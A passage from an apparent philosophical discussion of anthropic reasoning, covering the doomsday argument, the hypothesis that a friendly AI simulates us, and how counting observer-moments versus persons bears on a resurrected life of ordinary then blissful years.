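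Another commenter raised the doomsday argument, in which our apparently early place in history is a reason to think that the future probably won't contain vast numbers of people. If so, the many blissful people might never exist. The first commenter replied that this strengthened his case, because it would be another reason to think that no friendly AI is simulating us.

Resurrection is harder to rule out by counting. Suppose a revived person lives through 80 ordinary years and then 10,000 blissful ones. The ordinary years make up less than 1 per cent of her existence, so if we think of ourselves as a random moment in such a life, we should be surprised to find ourselves still in the ordinary part. If we think of ourselves as a random person, we should not be surprised, because everyone in the simulation goes through an ordinary life first. Philosophers disagree about which way of counting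 is right.
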